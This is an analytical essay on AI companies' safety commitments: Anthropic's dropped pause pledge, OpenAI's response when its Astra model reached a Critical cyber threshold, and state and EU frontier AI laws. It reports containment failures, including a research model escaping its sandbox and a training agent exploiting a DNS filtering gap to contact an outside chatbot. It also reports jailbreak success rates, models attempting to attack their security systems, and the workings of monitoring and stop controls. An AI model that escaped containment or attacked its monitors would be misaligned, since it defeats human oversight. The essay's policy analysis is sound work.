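Karnofsky's most distinctive argument is that the promise was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had reached certain thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or drastically slow down. He thought this could be extremely damaging to Anthropic and do the public little good, so he felt pressure to find that models fell short of those thresholds.

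Anthropic followed up only on the more worrying answers in its staff survey on Opus 4.6, which suggests how an assessment can become skewed without anyone lying. But the threshold was one of the less burdensome ones, so this is weak evidence for Karnofsky's argument.

Dropping the pause can remove a company's incentive to lie about crossing a threshold, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed commits a company to a pause costing $20 billion, while falsely denying it carries a 10 percent chance of being found out and losing $50 billion. The denial has an expected cost of $5 billion, so a company that considers only its own interests will lie. If declaring leads to no pause and costs only $1 billion, the same company will tell the truth.

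But the company would also tell the truth, and still have to pause, if outsiders had a 50 percent chance of catching a false denial, because lying would then cost it an expected $25 billion. So a company can become more honest by dropping the promise or by letting outsiders check its assessment. Anthropic dropped the promise and made only a limited commitment to outside checks.

Karnofsky explained that few organisations are suited to do the checking. Reviewers would see highly sensitive information and could damage the company unfairly, and many of the nonprofits with the right expertise might receive donations from Anthropic's employees. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create suitable reviewers by committing now to work with them.

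The incentive was foreseeable in 2023, because the company that stood to lose from a pause would also judge whether one was necessary. It remains, because an honest report that a model was unacceptably dangerous would still alarm customers and regulators, even if Anthropic no longer had to stop.

### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the old promises with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic grades its own progress, and missing a goal doesn't delay a model. The goals can change, but Anthropic (2026) promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it can't meet them. The public sees a redacted version of the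 roadmap.

Karnofsky expects realistic goals to motivate people better than impossible ones, much as a runner may go faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. He thinks the old policy influenced the company mostly because everyone there knew its leaders supported a public goal. He admits it is an open question whether the Roadmap will work as well without the threat of a pause.

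The results so far are encouraging, although Anthropic both set the goals and judged whether it had met them. By April it had met two of them. One was to launch "moonshot" research into much stronger security, which only required starting the projects. The other was to write an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic later achieved a goal that sounds more substantial, which was for its own staff and tools to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists this as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had "broadly achieved" the first goal of the moonshot projects, which was due by 30 September. It had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure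 as they would look under extreme security practices. The prototype may show what protection against states would involve, but it doesn't protect the weights of the models that customers use now.

In July, the company also changed a goal about Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It had planned to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, a change Anthropic called a clarification. If Anthropic revised the document in January and deployed the model in June, the deadline for updating the public version would move from April to September.

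The other new documents are Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also has to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's own contribution seems small given rivals' models. One report runs to more than 90 pages and includes a section on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

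The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic has sought some review before these conditions were met, and since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request more and has had to approve the reviewers. But in July Anthropic cut the number of employees entitled to the full report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's stated reasons, its growth and the sensitivity of the information, are plausible, but it had been relying on a wide internal readership to notice if the public version was misleading.

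Even a thorough report may not prompt anyone to act. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. A crude threshold still forces a decision at a particular time.

### Is the Roadmap closer to a plan?

The planning critique includes several demands, and the new documents meet some better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want a technical solution to alignment. The Roadmap schedules alignment work but doesn't contain a solution, and neither did the old thresholds. Campos wanted companies to estimate the risk and show that it was below a stated limit. The Risk Reports are a step towards this, because Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, but it hasn't set a limit that would make it stop.

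The new policy's biggest weakness is how little outsiders can learn from it about what Anthropic will decide. Version 2.2 specified what the company would do with a model that needed ASL-3 security and didn't have it. The new policy lists what the security team hopes to finish and by when, but not what will happen to the next model if the team fails. In a second post, Mowshowitz wrote that the policy left "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases".

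For the most capable models, though, the old policy offered only undefined safeguards and a promise to pause. Under the Roadmap, people are at least working on the problem. Whether this is an improvement depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise.

Suppose the safeguards had a 10 percent chance of being ready in time under the old policy, and the Roadmap raises this to 30 percent. Suppose also that Anthropic now has only a 5 percent chance of stopping if they aren't ready. The chance that either the safeguards or a pause protects the public is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 34 percent. If the old promise to pause had a 20 percent chance of holding, the chance of protection was 28 percent before the change, so the new policy is a modest improvement. If the promise had a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of protection fell from 91 percent to about 34 percent. The two policies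 are equally good if the old promise had about a 26 percent chance of holding.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, praised Anthropic for its transparency and its relatively detailed framework. But it said that companies' frameworks in general had "weak teeth", and recommended that Anthropic reverse changes made in version 3.0 of its framework.

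### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's first policy included the words "we commit to pause", which applied whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind its models. Anthropic also kept the right to amend the policy. People who accuse the company of breaking a promise cite the commitment and what employees said about it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to their commitments, as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Some said they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't. Habryka had been asking about what he saw as an earlier broken promise, that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Employees disputed that the company had ever promised this and offered the scaling policy as an explicit commitment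 he could hold it to. Karnofsky, by contrast, had been clear and consistent with him, Habryka said.

Habryka didn't name the employees, so outsiders can't check these conversations. But Mowshowitz also quotes Thomas, the Anthropic employee, who agreed that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas thought this showed poor judgement, including his own. His admission makes Habryka's account much more credible.

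Habryka also cited a public exchange from 2023, in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. In 2026, Hubinger defended this reply, saying that he had been describing what the text required and had never claimed that the text wouldn't change. He had also argued from the beginning that scaling policies would work only if governments turned them into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely, so he agreed that people should have less faith in the approach.

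Hubinger's 2023 essay supports what he says about regulation. But his defence is about how the policies were meant to reduce risk across the industry, whereas Habryka's complaint is about what Anthropic had led people to expect of it. The escape clause in Anthropic's commitment concerned rivals, and the pause was not conditional on governments passing laws.

It is unclear how many people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, because he saw the commitments as an attempt to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Karnofsky was surprised by how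 few specific examples he had seen of people making particular promises or basing important plans on them.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He gave the company credit for announcing the change before a model reached a threshold. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Both consider public anger useful because it is one of the few penalties for breaking a voluntary commitment. Karnofsky worries that the anger also makes companies afraid to admit and correct mistakes.

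Williams and Freund were more favourable overall. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the honest explanation, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Their main concern about the wider effects was that other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the Roadmap or the Risk Reports.

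The criticism continued in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitment. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The Center's newsletter counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Such a varied group is unlikely to agree on whether Anthropic should pause, so the count is mostly evidence of widespread distrust of the company.

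Anthropic did not breach the written terms of its policy, which allowed changes, but people who trusted its promise because of what its employees told them still have a complaint. Their position is similar to that of customers whose insurer cancels flood cover before there has been a flood. The insurer hasn't refused anyone's claim, and the contract may allow it to cancel, but if its agents had been telling customers they could count on the cover, anyone who had built a house by the river would have good reason to feel misled.

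### What the case shows about commercial pressure

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before declaring that any model had reached a threshold that required demanding safeguards, so nobody can know whether it would have paused, used the escape clause or decided that its models were just below the threshold.

The case shows that a company may abandon a burdensome commitment well before it has to act on it. In the new policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It acted on a forecast, as its leaders thought that within two years models could well reach the thresholds at which the commitment would be hard to keep. Karnofsky openly said that the damage a pause would do to the company was part of his reasoning.

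It is much harder to tell how far Anthropic acted out of commercial interest. A company that cared only about revenue would want to drop the promise before it cost the company money, but so might one that sincerely believed a pause would hand the lead to reckless rivals. An observer might start out thinking these two explanations equally likely, and expect the first kind of company to rewrite its policy 80 percent of the time and the second kind 50 percent. After seeing the rewrite, the observer should put the chance that the company cares only about revenue at about 62 percent. The rewrite is therefore some evidence of a purely commercial motive, but far from proof, and people at a real company are likely to have both motives.

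Anthropic would provide better evidence by making a substantial sacrifice for safety that its policy doesn't require. Mowshowitz expects it to keep releasing models almost regardless of which safeguards are ready. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so significantly hurts the company.

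## What happened when OpenAI's Astra reached a threshold

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before any model had clearly tested it. OpenAI's promise was still in force in August 2026, when the company found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### What the framework required

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave two ways for a model to reach that threshold. One is to find and develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, using tools but no human help. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could break into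 military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

Taken literally, the framework requires a halt at Critical only until OpenAI finishes writing a standard for the safeguards. A separate rule requires OpenAI to put adequate safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI had not yet made its planned update to the framework when Astra arrived, so it had a trigger but no ready-made standard.

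### From the first warning to the release

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on this uncertainty, as Anthropic had in its ASL-3 decision. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights, while work that already met them continued. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

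On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. A significant number of Astra jobs were also waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework because it needed to go beyond its current approach.

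The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

In the published results, Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built one attack that broke out of a hardened browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

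OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of the threshold, since a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. It deserves credit for not doing so, given the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to find that models had not reached thresholds. But by 1 September the safeguards were ready and the finding no longer prevented a release. We can learn more about the company from its decision on 7 August, when even a suspicion meant delay.

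OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get it within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people working on cyber defence.

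### Separating the two causes

In July, an OpenAI research model under test had escaped its isolated environment and entered outside systems. Astra was not involved, but the incident and the Astra finding came within weeks of each other, and news reports often conflated OpenAI's responses to the two.

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July incident |
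| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Mainly the July incident |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | The threshold finding |
| Monitored all of Astra's work with tools, beyond training and tests | The threshold finding |
| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Delayed Astra's release and limited access to its hacking abilities | The threshold finding |
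| Paused training again from 20 September to 1 October | A new containment failure |

The two-week pause got most of the attention, but it may not have resulted from the framework. In August OpenAI described it as part of a response to both developments. On 1 September it wrote more specifically that the pause had followed the July incident and was meant to harden its training systems. It gave no exact dates for the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, telling a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He said this earlier in the same week, before OpenAI announced anything about Astra.

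OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company also said the incident had shown how urgently safety needed to catch up with what its models could do.

The narrower pause, which covered Astra work that did not meet the new controls, is therefore the clearest example of the framework's fallback pause. Whether it amounted to the promised halt is debatable, because OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. OpenAI could reply that it had not confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold until September, and that the framework requires extra safeguards, rather than a complete halt, for a model that is only forecast to reach Critical. But the large run for future versions of Astra restarted four days before OpenAI announced that the threshold had been met.

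An outsider would also struggle to say what the Critical standard was. In the September post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing serious attacks with Astra, and quickly catch and contain the model if it acted without permission. OpenAI was promising results, and it judged for itself that it had achieved them.

### The September pause and the November controls

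On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, an agent in training was working on a search task when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and blocked the route at two independent layers.

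OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more alignment measures. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal.

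OpenAI paused because of something a model had done, not because a capability threshold required it. This is close to what supporters of retroactive if-then commitments wanted, though they had proposed a much longer pause.

The episode also tested the alarm system that OpenAI had described in August, which called for staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September the monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. These figures come from a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The alert may not have had top priority, but that is a long time to leave an agent running after it has found a way out.

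In November the company introduced a faster system for stopping a research model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also halts the output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds exclude the time spent deciding, so if that accounted for most of September's delay, the new system would have done little to shorten it.

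Other controls make escape harder. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divided a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff, and release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through the isolation so that engineers can find the gaps. Before staff start using a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it, because the model will then be able to reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

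Many of these controls apply to every frontier model, whether or not it has reached a threshold. In August OpenAI reserved its strictest monitoring for Astra because of the Critical finding, but by November it was monitoring all use of its frontier models in research. This made part of a conditional safeguard permanent, which a company should do if it can no longer be confident of spotting a dangerous model in time.

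### What OpenAI would probably have done anyway

OpenAI would very likely have slowed some of its work in August 2026 even without a Preparedness Framework, because it was already doing so after the July incident. It had also suspended staff access to another model that summer after seeing failures that its tests had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It did not need a threshold to pause in September either.

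Anthropic's behaviour supports the same conclusion. In mid-August it argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By early September it too had paused some training after incidents of its own (Fortune, 2026), although its policy no longer included its earlier commitment to pause. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

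OpenAI would probably have limited Astra's release as well, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public has strong reasons not to give every customer a tool that can break into well-defended computers.

The framework more plausibly affected how OpenAI treated Astra before release. A company worried about customers misusing a model has reason to restrict their access, but less reason to restrict its own researchers. OpenAI had written in advance that a Critical model was dangerous even in the laboratory. Within a day of its finding, it had paused some internal work and told the public why. Without a named threshold, staff could have spent much longer arguing about whether the test results justified an unusual response.

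This effect was hard to measure in August 2026 because the July incident had just given OpenAI a vivid demonstration of the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with a framework would slow internal work on a model like Astra 95 percent of the time, and that the same company without one would do so 70 percent of the time after a recent incident but only 30 percent of the time otherwise. The framework would then have made the difference in about a quarter of the slowdowns after an incident (25/95) and about two thirds of them otherwise (65/95).

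The framework may have contributed more before August. OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February, and says it strengthened its safeguards against misuse with each launch after that. When Astra arrived, the company had six months' practice and could improve existing filters and monitors instead of designing them from scratch. A forcing function is supposed to prompt this kind of early preparation, although OpenAI might have improved its filters anyway as its models became better at hacking.

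### What it cost, and what outsiders could check

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical threshold. The actual delay may have been shorter or longer, because the company had not announced a release date. The September pause also stopped OpenAI's most advanced research for 11 days.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures for them. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between jobs. Monitoring adds less than 20 percent to the company's total computing. If monitored work made up half of that total, for example, the increase would be 10 percent. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

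OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks that had little to do with security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for developers using Astra in their own software, the task would stop.

The delay also had some value for the company. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have followed without a pause. If he was right, OpenAI gave up less by waiting than the length of the delay suggests.

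Outsiders could see when Astra came out and who had access to it, and the maintainers of V8 could confirm the two new flaws. But outsiders had no way to check which training jobs had stopped, or whether the run that restarted on 28 August met the new requirements. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later published independent reports on the July incident, which is a separate question from whether Astra was safe to release.

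The safeguard results were also OpenAI's own. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to jailbreak it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so jailbreaks succeeded about a fifth as often. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one answer. Astra's safety against misuse depends heavily on the filters and account monitoring that back up its refusals.

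OpenAI also tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging if Astra did not recognise that it was being tested.

### A trigger that worked, or a short delay?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as keeping a promise, saying the company had always intended to act if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who has often criticised the company, also saw the slowdown as a positive sign. In her view, "pacing" development means that companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

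The less flattering reading is that OpenAI delayed a model for a few weeks and then decided for itself that it had done enough. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and nothing guaranteed they would take the time they needed. Freedman expected the length and quality of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

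Both accounts fit the facts because they concern different parts of the commitment. There is good evidence that the trigger worked. OpenAI reported an ambiguous finding against its commercial interest while its main rival was saying that it did not need to pause. OpenAI also did not invoke the provision that would have let it relax its safeguards because of a rival's conduct. This case contradicts the prediction that companies would always explain such findings away.

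There is much less evidence that OpenAI would keep a promise to stop when stopping required a large sacrifice. Astra's delay lasted about a month, and in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to delay a release, a wait that long was worthwhile even without a promise. OpenAI already had most of the necessary tools and could see how to build the rest. The commitment would have been much harder to keep if the safeguards had needed a year, or if tests had kept showing that Astra would attack its own security systems.

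OpenAI's decision to rewrite the framework halfway through also limits what anyone can conclude. The company kept the old rules in force and judged Astra's release by them, but within 11 days of its first Critical finding, it announced that they needed replacing. The reason it gave is sensible, since a framework built mostly around releases did not fit models that could cause harm in training. Whether the new rules constrain the company more will depend on who decides when a pause can end.

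### Mythos Preview: restraint without a trigger

In April 2026, four months before the Astra finding, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release for similar reasons, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. No formal threshold required this restriction, because Anthropic had removed cyberattack capabilities from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. In August the company was still working on new benchmarks for such capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

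Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted the resemblance between the two releases. If anything, Anthropic held back for longer, waiting until June to release a safer version of Mythos for general use. Even then, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

So a developer can show restraint without committing to it beforehand, and OpenAI's commitment didn't necessarily cause its restraint. Voluntary caution is also unusually likely when the danger is hacking. The evidence is hard to dismiss when a model produces working attacks, and a phased release clearly helps, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. A company has no such reason to delay a model whose main danger is that it speeds up AI research, and might even gain by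 keeping the model for itself.

Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI limited both Astra's release and its own work on the model. That difference fits the idea that a prior commitment has most effect on what a company does internally, but the July incident could also explain it. Because both companies chose caution, the comparison can't show what effect a threshold has when a company's leaders would rather go ahead.

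The Astra case shows that a threshold gives people a specific rule to cite when they criticise a company's release decision. OpenAI's employees, its board and the press could all have quoted the rule it was breaking if it had released Astra on 8 August without new safeguards. Critics could have called Anthropic reckless if it had released Mythos Preview to all its customers in April, but they could not have pointed to a cyber threshold that it had ignored.

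## What the law adds to voluntary commitments

Critics can shame a company that breaks its own rule, but only a court or regulator can fine the company. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky sketched how voluntary commitments might become enforceable. For a year or two, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish if-then commitments. From about 2025 or 2026, attention would shift to formal industry standards and outside audits. Once the practices had matured, perhaps in as little as two years, policymakers could write regulations based on the ones that had worked. He thought these regulations should end up stricter than the rules developers would set for themselves.

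Legislators moved faster than this, regulating before the audits that were supposed to prepare for regulation. California's governor signed the first US law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The first state requirement for an outside audit doesn't start until 2028. The state laws mostly enforce whatever commitments the companies write.

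### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A law can require a developer to publish its safety framework, follow that framework, meet an external standard of acceptable risk, or stop work. The differences matter most when a company writes a bad framework. If the company only has to publish the framework, everyone can see that it is inadequate. If the company also has to follow it, the company must carry out the inadequate measures it wrote down. The inadequacy itself is a violation only if the law sets an external standard, and the company has to halt work in the meantime only if the law also imposes a duty to stop.

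| | Publish a framework | Follow it | Meet an outside standard | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2028 | Yes, with New York's fines and a yearly audit | No | As in California |
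| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, for companies that sign the Code | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Partly | If the company finds the risk unacceptable, or the Commission orders a recall |

The main duties in the state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the law doesn't set any capability threshold or name any safeguard, so a company could put its trigger at almost any level of capability and its framework would still comply.

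An earlier draft of SB 53 was somewhat tougher. A California State Assembly analysis describes a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law has no such requirement. Late amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York made the same tenfold cut, which left maximum fines of $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

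These fines are small compared with the money at stake. The company in the earlier example, which loses $1 billion for every month it delays a model, would lose $1 million in about 44 minutes of delay. California's attorney general might be able to count several violations, but even one a day for a month would bring fines of only about $30 million, or 3 percent of what the company gained by going ahead.

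The laws probably do more by making a breach harder to hide. All three forbid a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations. A company that quietly breaks its framework now risks being reported by its own staff and being found to have misled a state government.

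The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes paperwork a condition of developing a model at all. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which gives details such as the developer's address, main owners and contact person. A developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

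Of the three states, Illinois went furthest in checking compliance. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly independent audit as the main difference from the other two states' laws. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, gives auditors access to unredacted documents. It bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

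The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good, so a company with weak safeguards could pass every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because the leading developers will operate in all three states. If so, that standard mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own rules.

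### Changing the promise before it binds

A company could get around a law like this by rewriting its framework. All three states address this in nearly the same words. A company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to get approval or give advance notice, and the same rule applies whether the change strengthens a safeguard or removes one.

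The 30-day deadline for publishing a change also starts when the change is made, so a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish the new text four weeks later. The transparency report it has to publish with the model might reveal some of this. The statutes don't make clear whether the old published version still binds the company during those weeks, and a court might have to decide.

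A company can raise the thresholds in its framework but can't remove them, because they are among the subjects the law requires it to cover. Its justification for a change also can't be materially misleading. If a company told the public that a safeguard had proved unnecessary when its own engineers had found the opposite, it could be fined for the explanation even though the change was legal.

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. If the RSP counted as Anthropic's framework under the law, the company easily complied by publishing the new policy and its reasons the same day. SB 53 did not prevent or delay the change. It is also unclear whether a company must include its voluntary commitments in its legal framework. If not, it could keep a modest document for the attorney general and publish more ambitious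 commitments separately.

OpenAI's position in August was different, because it still had a demanding rule in force when Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. If the Preparedness Framework was its legal framework, releasing Astra without the required safeguards would have broken California law as well as a promise. So while a commitment remains in force, the law raises the penalty for suddenly breaking it and pushes a company that wants to escape it towards changing the text openly.

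How much that helps depends on how hard it is for a company to rewrite its promise. In the earlier example, ruling out secret breaches lengthened the pause a company would accept from four months to only five, because it could still rewrite its promise. Better audits can't lengthen the pause further, so legislators who want a longer one would have to make rewriting harder, for instance with the kind of notice period discussed earlier.

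The state laws also strengthen companies' incentive to make vague commitments. A company that promises to halt at a precise threshold can break the law by continuing, but it would be very hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures." The critic in the 2023 dialogue had already noticed that companies promise less when they expect their policies to bind them. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Its new AI office can also require more reporting and publication, which might include advance notice of changes. Neither provision lets New York decide what the safeguards should be.

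### Does the EU Code already forbid going ahead?

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly meaning large-scale harms that come with frontier capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

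Someone who wants if-then commitments in law could argue that Europe already has them, in stronger form. Companies that sign the safety chapter may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". That reverses the burden of proof, because a company that is unsure whether the risk is acceptable shouldn't go ahead.

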